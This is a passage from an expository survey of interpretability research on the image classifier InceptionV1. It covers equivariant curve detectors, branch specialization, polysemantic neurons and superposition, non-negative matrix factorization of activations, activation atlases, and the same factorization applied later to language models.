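The weights have the same symmetry. If a transformation $T$ turns neuron $a$ into its rotated copy $T(a)$, and does the same for a later neuron $b$, then approximately

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

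where the grid of weights also rotates. In the high-low frequency detectors, only the later neurons rotate, because the two factors have no orientation. The reverse happens when colour-contrast neurons at several angles combine into a neuron for one colour surrounded by another. Between early and later curve detectors, both ends rotate.

The weights rotate in step with the labels, which would be hard to explain if people had only imagined the curves and textures in the optimised images. But this evidence is weaker than it would be if the labels and weights were fully independent, because the team looked at weights when it sorted the neurons. It also chose some examples for their clean weights, including four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, and did not count how many families follow the rule this well.

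A prediction about a new network avoids part of this problem. Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors. The rotated copies prove nothing here because the design guaranteed them, but it did not guarantee that the copied neurons would detect familiar features.

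This prediction could have failed, but it was fairly loose, because the team matched the families by eye and the new model classified images very badly.

Equivariance also saves work, because someone who understands one neuron in a family understands most of what the others do. Olah and colleagues compare such a family to a function copied throughout a computer program. But they warn that a neuron may have slightly different connections or an exception of its own, which a description of the family would miss.

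### Neurons that share a branch

The position of neurons within a layer provides a different check on their labels. The design of an Inception module doesn't assign features to particular branches, but *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that neurons with related labels are concentrated in the same branch. All nine of mixed3a's black-and-white versus colour detectors are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. All thirty curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in that layer's 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of its 480 neurons.

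If labels had nothing to do with branches, the chance of this would be roughly

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{32}{256}\Bigr)^{9}\approx 7\times10^{-9}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Bigl(\tfrac{96}{480}\Bigr)^{30}\approx 10^{-21}$$

These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the team calculated them after noticing the pattern. The people who assigned the labels could also see the weights, and a 5 × 5 grid shows which branch a neuron is in. Even so, neither problem could plausibly account for a result of thirty out of thirty.

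The larger patch may be part of the explanation, since it should suit curves. Voss and her co-authors argue that patch size cannot be the only cause, because the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a contains no curve detectors and the one in mixed3b contains no colour detectors. They suggest that training reinforces small early differences. A branch that happens to have features useful for detecting curves would develop more curve detectors, which would in turn lead training to improve those features.

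The grouping also seems to exist without branches. The researchers used the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, to look for the main differences in which neurons connect to which. The largest difference appeared to be between colour and black-and-white neurons, and the second largest was in frequency. When they trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, the branches separated roughly by colour and frequency.

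Bozoukov, in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports further examples in mixed4a to mixed4e, using learned features instead of neurons.

Branch specialization is strong evidence that labels such as "curve-related" correspond to something in the network. But it places the information about curves in a group of neurons, so it is no evidence for single neurons over other directions in the same branch. If someone mixed the 96 neurons of the 5 × 5 branch into 96 new directions, the information about curves would still be in that branch.

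### Is the family the better unit?

Orientation varies smoothly, and the ten curve detectors only sample it. One neuron's activation cannot give the angle of a curve, because a faint curve at the preferred angle can produce the same value as a strong one that is slightly off. Two neighbours together can. Suppose neurons A and B prefer angles 36 degrees apart and have equally tall Gaussian tuning curves with a width of 18 degrees. For a curve $\theta$ degrees from A's preferred angle, on B's side,

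$$\ln\frac{A}{B}=\frac{(36-\theta)^2-\theta^2}{2\cdot18^2}=2-\frac{\theta}{9}$$

At $\theta=10$, the two neurons' activations are 86% and 35% of their maximum. If the curve fades and both activations halve, their ratio still gives 10 degrees. Recovering the exact angle therefore requires both neurons.

The gaps between the angles these neurons detect also suggest that individual neurons don't capture everything the layer represents. Nothing about curves explains why the network would have a detector at one angle but none at a nearby one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found learned combinations of neurons that respond at several of the missing angles, so a list of the ten neurons was incomplete.

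Fel and colleagues take this idea furthest, with a single block for curves at all orientations. They argue that any method that assigns one direction to each feature will cut a continuous variable into slices, whether or not the network does. They tested this on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres. A standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% of the variation in each shape, even with several of its directions combined, while their block methods recovered 93% to 97%. The test shows that slicing can come from the method, but they built the data to fit their theory.

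The faster waves in the curve block, which repeat two or three times per turn, are not noise. A simulated response with only the slowest wave and matching noise put about 0.04% of its variance in each of the faster ones, compared with 18% and 12% in the real block. But ten neurons with overlapping tuning curves would produce similar waves, so the waves are not evidence for one continuous feature over a set of separate detectors. In the network's raw response to curves, the first four waves had 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% of the variance. A row of evenly spaced, identical Gaussian detectors with a width of 20 degrees would produce shares of about 43%, 30%, 16% and 7%.

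Gorton tried to find where one family ends and another begins without using hand-made categories. The method compared every pair of learned features in mixed3b at the rotation or reflection that made them most alike. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families in the team's catalogue, and did so more clearly than the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This comparison groups rotated copies almost by definition, but it doesn't by itself separate curves from boundaries, so that separation supports the catalogue. Some divisions were still gradual, and one cluster ran smoothly from rounded divots to sharp corners.

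The family is probably the better unit for explaining what a layer represents about a smooth variable such as orientation. But it is too coarse for explaining many of the connections, where it matters which member of the family is firing. A circle detector combines curves at every angle, but the boundary detector 3b:345 depends on the high-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries, and a later curve detector needs opposite weights from early curve detectors at opposite angles. Many neurons in mixed3b belong to no clear family, so the choice between family and member does not arise for them.

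## What of the neurons that respond to unrelated things?

Some neurons in InceptionV1 belong to no family and fit no single description. The best-known example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* concluded from such examples in 2017 that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

The group knew about the problem more than two years before *Zoom In*. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that "many neurons" lack a clean meaning. It suggested showing several optimised images for such a neuron, or labelling a rotated set of directions instead of individual neurons. *Zoom In* called polysemantic neurons a major challenge.

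Olah and colleagues argue that a neuron responding to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts is not detecting some subtle shared feature, because its optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Headlights sit on a car much as eyes sit on a face, but the cat legs make a shared face-like shape unlikely. A hidden common factor can be harder to rule out in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word form. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank".

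### Several views of one thing

Neuron 9 of mixed5a responds to things that look different but has one meaning, like the dog-head neuron that fires for heads facing left or right. The diversity term produced images of several kinds of ball for neuron 9.

One practical test is whether the known cases help predict new ones. Someone who has seen a neuron respond to footballs and golf balls would guess that it also responds to tennis balls, but nobody who knew only that a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts would guess that it also responds to cat legs.

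The weights provide further evidence. In the dog circuit, the two cases come from mirrored pathways, but there is no reason to expect the inputs for cat legs and car fronts to mirror each other. The two kinds of neuron should also differ in how later layers can use them. A later dog neuron can use the dog-head neuron directly, but a later cat neuron that takes input from 4e:55 needs other inputs to rule out cars.

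Newer methods compare cases automatically. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a neuron's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and measures how far the clusters diverge. Images of cats and car fronts should end up far apart, while images of left-facing and right-facing dogs should end up close together. This makes the judgement repeatable, but it still depends on which images the model gives similar vectors.

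### One weight for twenty-five connections

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Suppose 4e:55 has a positive weight to a later neuron that responds to trucks and foxes. The weight might help the later neuron recognise trucks from their shiny fronts, or foxes from their cat-like faces. Whatever its use, the weight also lets a cat's face activate a neuron that responds to trucks. Since 4e:55 responds to three things and the later neuron to two, the weight connects six pairs, and only one or two of them may be useful to the network. The problem grows along a pathway, since a chain of three neurons that each respond to five things allows 125 combinations.

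A researcher can still list a polysemantic neuron's meanings and trace some of its connections. But Elhage and colleagues write that the analysis in the circuits articles was possible only because the weights connected neurons that were not polysemantic. The clear circuits for curves and dog heads are therefore poor evidence about layers where many neurons are polysemantic.

### Cars among the dog detectors

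*Zoom In* describes a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image with windows at the top. In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and no neuron there is an equally clean car detector.

An invented example with two neurons shows how such a code can work. Let dog A produce the activations (1, 0), dog B (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). A later unit can then detect the car by computing

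$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2-1)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the activations of the two neurons. Two more units can recover the dogs by subtracting one neuron from the other.

| Image | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Car: ReLU($n_1+n_2-1$) | Dog A: ReLU($n_1-n_2$) | Dog B: ReLU($n_2-n_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

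Two neurons thus represent three features, and each looks polysemantic because it responds to one kind of dog and to cars. The code fails when both kinds of dog appear together, because they produce the same activations as a car and no later layer can distinguish the two cases. If the two kinds appear independently, each in 1% of patches, they appear together in one patch out of 10,000, but if each appears in half of all patches, they appear together in a quarter of them and the code is nearly useless.

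Olah and colleagues give a similar reason for the mixing in InceptionV1. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can recover the dog feature accurately, and the network does not have to dedicate a whole neuron to cars. They call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so the claim is that sharing neurons helped reduce the network's errors.

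Their argument depends on the clean car neuron in mixed4c, which shows that the network had separated cars from dogs before mixing them in mixed4d. If they had been mixed at every stage, the network might have failed to separate them. A neuron in mixed4d could have copied the car neuron with one strong weight. That would have used one of the layer's 528 neurons, so a shortage of neurons is a plausible reason for the mixing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) agrees that polysemanticity is "not necessarily a training failure".

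This is suggestive evidence from a single circuit. *Zoom In* doesn't measure how well later layers recover cars or dogs, or test whether a dedicated car neuron in mixed4d would have left too little room for something else.

### Superposition in small trained networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the general idea in 2022 on networks small enough to understand completely. They made artificial inputs from $n$ features. Each feature was absent with probability $S$ and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then restore it:

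$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Training minimised the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features. When features were common, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap, which a version without the final ReLU never did.

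The ReLU can remove interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the reading of another. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a case where a network stores two features as a single number, $h=f_1-f_2$. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. One ReLU reads the positive part of $h$ and another reads the negative part, so the result is wrong only when both features are present. At $p=1\%$, these readings explain about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading explains 50%. Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent would give 50 times the total squared error of the ReLU readings.

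This first model has no activation function on $h$, so its hidden axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, as in InceptionV1. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when every feature was present at least half the time. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features.

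The shared code closely resembles the invented one. One feature has weights in the direction (1, 1). The other two have weights in opposite directions at right angles to it, so apart from scale they must be (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the three features give (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). But when the two opposite features are equally strong, their weighted inputs cancel, so the network detects neither, whereas the invented code would confuse the pair with the third feature.

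These results show that gradient descent can find such codes. But in this experiment, the researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest error. The displayed networks are therefore better evidence of which code works best than of what one training run will produce, though typical solutions were often similar.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the sharing as a budget, in which a limited number of dimensions forces a trade-off between features. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its share of the budget is

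$$C_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction overlaps with no other has a share of 1. In the invented example, each dog feature has a share of 0.5 and the car feature has 0.67. The total is 1.67, and it cannot exceed 2, the number of neurons.

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. As features became rarer, a few neurons first came to represent many features while the rest still represented one each, and eventually all of them became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. The inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would nearly all contain its main feature, and the other features would appear only at weaker activations. A dog neuron with a smaller weight for the car feature could therefore look like a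 pure dog detector in a list of the images that activate it most.

The theory could also explain why InceptionV1's later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Floppy ears are rarer than edges, and rarer features interfere with each other less when they share a neuron. But the researchers already knew about this trend, so explaining it supports the theory less than predicting it would have. They say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

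### Other explanations

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still do not overlap and there are still as many neurons as features. They therefore reserve the term "superposition" for features whose directions overlap and whose values a single decoder can still recover.

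The ReLU makes rotated codes less likely in InceptionV1, but neither it nor the car circuit alone rules them out. If mixed4d has as many neurons as features, a car feature spread over several dog neurons could be part of a code with no overlap. Nobody has counted the layer's features, so the claim that they outnumber its neurons is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

Neurons may also become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* argues that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Before training, each neuron's random weights match some features slightly better than others, and training strengthens those matches. If the same neuron starts as the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

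Such coincidences are common even in wide layers. If 256 features each start out with a random best neuron among 4,096, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

$$\frac{256\times255}{2\times4096}\approx 8$$

In small trained networks, roughly half of these coincidences lasted. The features never appeared together in that experiment, and the result probably depends on this, because otherwise the mixture would cause errors that training could reduce.

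Chance could explain a neuron like 4e:55, but it fits the car circuit less well, because the process tends to give each feature to one neuron, while mixed4d spreads cars over several. The clean neuron in mixed4c is consistent with both explanations, since the two layers learn at the same time and a coincidence could occur in mixed4d whatever happened in mixed4c. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents chance as an additional cause, so a network could contain polysemantic neurons with either cause.

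### How common are they?

No one seems to have published a count of the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of such neurons rises with depth but give no figures. The closest evidence comes from related networks and from measures based on different definitions of polysemanticity.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, found another example in a version of InceptionV1. Neuron 233 in the layer that Distill calls mixed5a seemed to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps boats. Their version used batch normalisation, which the original lacked, so its neurons are not the ones the Distill team studied. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that most of the neurons analysed in one late layer of Inception V3, a later design, were polysemantic to some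 degree.

Counts for other image classifiers vary widely:

- *PURE* (2024) sorted the example images for each of 2,048 neurons into two clusters. For a few hundred neurons, this made the images within each group much more alike, which suggests that those neurons had more than one meaning.
- La Rosa and colleagues cite a figure of 31% for neurons at their highest activations. Across the whole range of activation, they put the share at about 85%.
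- *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two layers of one network. The median score in the deeper layer was higher than the scores of three quarters of the neurons in the earlier one.

The rise from 31% to 85% shows how much the answer depends on which activations are counted. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks get the same kinds of generic labels, so some of the rise may come from weak activations that have no real meaning. The difference between layers supports the trend that Elhage and colleagues describe, at least in one other network.

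### Proposed remedies

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or to train networks that have no such neurons. An unfolded version of 4e:55 might have separate units for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, each with its own weights. *PURE* later took a similar approach by splitting a neuron according to the circuits that make it fire.

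Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their small networks by penalising the total size of the activations, but the networks then made larger errors. They expected real networks to perform much worse without superposition too, since a network that shares neurons between features can perform like a bigger one that doesn't. But *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found, on one artificial task, that starting training with negative biases gave more neurons a single meaning without reducing accuracy.

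The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and look for more directions than it has neurons, as sparse autoencoders later did in InceptionV1. On a small scale, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* separated a neuron that responded to apples and sports into two directions with clearer meanings.

Black and colleagues doubt that directions will be enough, because the meaning of a direction can change with its strength. In the invented code, an activation vector of (1, 0) stands for dog A, but at twice the strength, (2, 0), the car unit also fires, since 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. When Black and colleagues increased all the activations that a cougar caused in one layer, the network classified the cougar as a cheetah.

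Black and colleagues propose describing a layer by regions instead, called polytopes. Every point in a region turns on the same later neurons, so the rest of the network behaves like a linear function there. This description is exact for a ReLU network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. There are too many to label one by one, so they look for groups of neighbouring regions that share a meaning.

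## Why did the same researchers also break activations into groups of neurons?

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a layer of InceptionV1 would have too many for a person to follow on a single photograph. Members of the Distill group therefore also looked for larger units. In 2018 they grouped neurons that fire together, and in 2019 they drew maps of whole activation vectors.

### A dictionary of pictures

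When Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they wrote that asking which neurons fire on a photograph normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit". Their alternative, the semantic dictionary, pairs each neuron's activation with its optimised image and sorts the pairs by activation size. For a photograph of a Labrador, the top entries might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

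The entries are pictures because names lose information. GoogLeNet has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the ears' droopiness, length and surroundings. A dictionary of words would probably list them all as "floppy ear". Other patterns have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that the dictionary works only if a neuron means roughly the same thing in every image and its optimised image shows that meaning. A polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55 fails the first condition, since its entry could show a cat's face when a car had made it fire. But the dictionary doesn't have to be built from neurons, because any direction in a layer can have an optimised image and an activation.

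The other difficulty is the number of activations. For one photograph, the cube for mixed4d holds 103,488 of them. Adding them up over the positions leaves 528 numbers but loses where each thing was, while adding them up over the neurons leaves 196 but loses what was there. Olah and his co-authors thought that even hundreds of channels could overwhelm a user, and that it would take hours to understand all the channels with a slight effect on the output.

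### Factorizing the activations

Neurons that fire together at the same places can share one entry. To find them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the method that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* later applied to weights. They flattened the cube of activations into a matrix $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices, $S$ and $C$, whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

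$$\min_{S,C}\;\sum_{p,k}\Bigl(A_{pk}-\sum_{g=1}^{r}S_{pg}\,C_{gk}\Bigr)^2\qquad\text{with }S_{pg}\ge0,\;C_{gk}\ge0$$

Here $p$ indexes positions, $k$ neurons and $g$ groups, and the researcher chooses the number of groups, $r$. Row $g$ of $C$ gives the weight of each neuron in group $g$. Column $g$ of $S$ gives the group's strength at each position, which can be shown as a heat map on the 14 × 14 grid.

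For example, a layer with three positions and three neurons might have this exact solution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two neurons fire at the first two positions, always in the ratio 2 to 1, so they form one group. This group has a strength of 2 at the first position and 1 at the second. The third neuron fires alone at the third position and forms a group by itself, so NMF can return a single neuron when that fits the activations best.

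Grouping saves no space in the example, because $S$ and $C$ together hold 12 numbers and $A$ holds only 9. In mixed4d, however, six groups would take 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

The 2018 article calls these units "neuron groups". The team later used the same name for families such as the curve detectors, so "activation factors" is clearer.

### Why the numbers cannot be negative

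Without this condition, the same matrix has many other exact solutions, such as

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\2&1&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both factors now contain all three neurons. The third neuron is not firing at the first position, but one factor adds it there and the other cancels it. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) point out in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that principal component analysis (PCA) generally involves such cancellation, which makes its factors hard to interpret. NMF avoids this because its factors can only add. In the example, the only exact two-factor NMF solutions are the first one and versions that rescale or reorder its factors.

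ReLU outputs suit this method because they are never negative. *CRAFT* (2022), a later method for image classifiers, also relies on the fact that the condition encourages zeros in both matrices, so each factor tends to involve few neurons, and each position few factors. NMF describes the activations less efficiently than a method without the condition. Olah and his co-authors accepted this because the groups seemed more independent and meaningful in their experience, but they gave no measurements.

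A test on an artificial layer was less favourable to NMF. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a bank of 28 stripe filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark), then checked whether standard methods would recover these three properties from the activations. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent sources, recovered all three, PCA recovered two and NMF recovered none. Dey and colleagues suspect that NMF failed because it doesn't allow negative numbers. This could matter for phase because a dark-to-light edge and a light-to-dark edge are opposites, and an NMF factor can only be absent or present to some degree.

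The test used only one artificial layer, and the researchers judged the results by eye while looking for properties they already knew. It also used NMF for a different purpose than the 2018 article, which used it to find things in a picture, such as an ear or a patch of grass. The result is a reason not to expect NMF to recover a smoothly varying property such as the angle of a curve.

### What the factors leave out

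Any summary of this kind loses part of the activations, and the 2018 article doesn't report how much. NMF minimises squared error, so large activations affect the factors most. Leaving out a neuron whose activation never exceeds 0.1 adds at most 0.01 to the error at each position, so the factors can omit it even if it has a large weight in later layers.

Olah and his co-authors therefore proposed choosing what to factorize according to the question. A factorization of the activations shows what the network detected, one of the gradients shows what would change its output, and one of the attributions shows what caused the output it gave. Suppose that the class score for "Labrador" rises by 0, 5 and 1 for each unit of activation of the three neurons in the example. Multiplying each column by its gradient gives the attributions, and these have the exact factorization

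$$\begin{pmatrix}0&10&0\\0&5&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&5&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first neuron has disappeared from its group because it has no effect on the score, even though it had the largest activation. Real attributions are often negative, so plain NMF would need some adjustment.

The researchers also wanted the groups in one layer to combine naturally into the groups in the next. They split each activation into several entries, one for each group in the next layer, in proportion to how much the activation contributed to that group. They then factorized the enlarged matrix. They were not confident that this was the best method.

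Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. Collins and colleagues applied NMF to the activations that photographs of a gymnast produced in the last convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-19. With one factor, the method covered most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it distinguished her arms from her legs, and with four it also marked the beam. All four descriptions are reasonable, and the method doesn't determine which contains the network's own units.

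### One image or many?

Olah and his co-authors calculated new groups for every image and wrote that reusing them on another image would not be effective. The small example shows why. If $C$ stays fixed, a new position with activations (6, 3, 6) can be matched exactly, as 3 times the first factor plus 2 times the second. But at a position with activations (0, 5, 0), the second neuron fires without the first, and the closest match is (2, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 20 out of a possible 25. A handful of groups fitted to a dog and a cat would probably describe a picture of flowers just as badly.

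Other researchers avoided this problem by factorizing many images together. Collins and colleagues stacked the matrices of several related photographs so that one factor could mark the same part in all of them. This worked with as few as five photographs, and even for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which are not ImageNet categories. *CRAFT* finds its factors in random crops of many images. *Sparks of Explainability* describes how to then keep $C$ fixed and calculate only the non-negative strengths that best reproduce a new image. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) does something similar for a chess program, with the 64 squares of the board as positions and 256 channels as columns.

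Carter and Olah later co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, which provides the best causal evidence for shared factors. It studies a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers factorized the activations from a few thousand moments of play and found factors for buzzsaws, coins and enemies. They then edited the network's weights by hand so that it could no longer detect the feature they had identified as buzzsaws.

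The edited network lost 12.76% of 10,000 levels to buzzsaws, compared with 0.37% before the edit, and the rates of other kinds of failure hardly changed, so the factor had the predicted role. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network was still detecting many buzzsaws in some other way. Some factors also had unclear meanings, including one the researchers labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

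The same study provides some evidence that NMF does not make just any network look meaningful. Two researchers rated the factors of networks trained on different numbers of game levels. On average, they found about 20% of the factors interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and varied a lot between the two researchers, who could also partly guess which network they were looking at.

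### The Activation Atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and his co-authors stopped splitting activation vectors into parts and studied them whole. They collected a million activation vectors, one per training image, each from a random position away from the edges. They then used a program called UMAP to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones near each other.

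The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimised an image for each average. To optimise an image for a vector $v$, they increased

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector that the image produces. This is the usual product $h\cdot v$ multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The second part rewards an image for reproducing the right mixture of neurons. If $v$ is (3, 4), for instance, both (0, 10) and (4.8, 6.4) give a product of 40, but only the second has the right proportions. With $n=2$, the first scores 25.6 and the second still scores 40.

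The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur and backs below them, then legs and feet, bare ground, sand and finally water. Another region contains many people, although very few ImageNet categories are about people. The atlases also show how concepts combine in later layers. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate, and both support the category "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell seems to show the two together. In mixed4d, the evidence for "fireboat" comes from separate regions for windows, cranes and water, and the region for windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

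Carter and his co-authors justified this approach by comparing neurons to letters and their common combinations to words. This is a good argument for looking at combinations, but it understates how meaningful many neurons are on their own. A curve detector responds to curves whichever other neurons are firing, whereas the letter "b" has no meaning by itself. The comparison fits polysemantic neurons better, because what they indicate depends on the activations of other neurons.

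### A baseball and a shark

The researchers also used the atlas to predict a mistake the network would make. They compared the regions that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". Among the shark regions, they found a cell whose image resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. In mixed5b, this cell supported several kinds of ball, and "baseball" most of all. They therefore pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. When they used a larger baseball, the network classified it as a baseball.

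They found a similar link between scuba divers and steam locomotives, apparently because the network uses the same evidence for an air tank and for the round metal parts of an engine. They tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant category. The patches changed the classification to the intended category in about 2 out of 5 images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the pictures did more than cover part of the original object.

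People predicted specific errors from the atlas and many of them occurred, which is fairly strong evidence that the atlas shows something the network uses. This also addresses the worry that an average may not resemble any of the vectors behind it. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which no image produced. A cell that looks like both a baseball and a shark could come from averaging two unrelated groups, but then we would not expect adding a baseball to a picture of a whale to make the network more likely to classify it as a shark.

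But the team chose the patches by hand, tested only one network and noted that many comparisons between categories yield no such patch. Patches made by an optimiser for the same purpose work much more reliably. The experiment also doesn't show that the average vector is a better unit than the neuron. The article's "detector" is a mixture of neurons that still responds to two unrelated things, so moving from neurons to combinations didn't remove the ambiguity.

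### What the map loses

Carter and his co-authors acknowledge that an atlas loses the compositional structure of the activations. A few hundred neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas shows only combinations that occurred in the sample. If it has one cell for red balls and another for green leaves, a reader can't use them to work out how the network would represent a red leaf.

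The result also depends on the data and the settings. An atlas made from ImageNet cannot show how the network responds to things missing from ImageNet. Using 100,000 vectors instead of a million was often enough. The layout programs UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps, and a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages. Similar features also appear in unrelated places in different layers' atlases, so a reader cannot follow them between layers. The team tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods instead, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

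Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two also discards much information, as Dey and colleagues point out. In the atlas of mixed4c, Carter and his co-authors traced paths along which the number of fruits or people seemed to increase. They drew these paths after flattening the activations and did not know what the paths looked like in the original 512 dimensions.

### A summary or a replacement?

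The Distill group used both methods in 2018 and 2019 to summarise the neurons, not to replace them. A factor that exists for only one image isn't useful for tracing circuits, because nobody can label it once and then follow its weights through the network. NMF also depends on the neurons as axes, whether it is applied to activations or weights.

The atlas barely depends on the neurons, because its layout is based on the distances and angles between activation vectors and would hardly change if those vectors were rotated. An atlas full of recognisable things is therefore not evidence for or against neurons as good units.

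Factors shared across many images are a stronger alternative to neurons. Each is a fixed direction, so a researcher can label it, calculate its weights to other layers and test it by editing the network, as the CoinRun study did. The circuits articles instead kept neurons as the unit for InceptionV1's activations and used factorization mainly on weights.

### The return in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) later applied a relaxed version of this factorization to neurons inside the layers of the language models GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. These neurons can have negative activations, which a sum of non-negative parts cannot reproduce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that adjusting the activations to fit NMF may distort their structure, and notes that Yun and colleagues had already used a similar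 relaxed method on BERT in 2021.

The relaxed method, semi-NMF, allows negative numbers in $C$ but not in $S$, which brings back some of the cancellation. In the small example, the first factor could now be (2, 1, −1), with a little of the second factor added to cancel the −1. Shafran and colleagues limit the cancellation by setting all but the largest weights in each factor to zero, so that each factor is a small group of neurons. The rows of $A$ are now words or parts of words from a large collection of text instead of positions in one image, so the factors are the same for every input.

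The researchers compared the factors with sparse autoencoder features in two ways. In the first test, a language model described each factor from the text that activated it most, then wrote new sentences, some that fit the description and some that did not. More than three quarters of the factors matched the fitting sentences better than the others, and overall the factors did about as well as the sparse autoencoder features. In the second test, the researchers strengthened a factor while the model continued the words "I think that", and checked whether the text moved towards the described concept and stayed fluent. The factors did better than the sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples of each concept.

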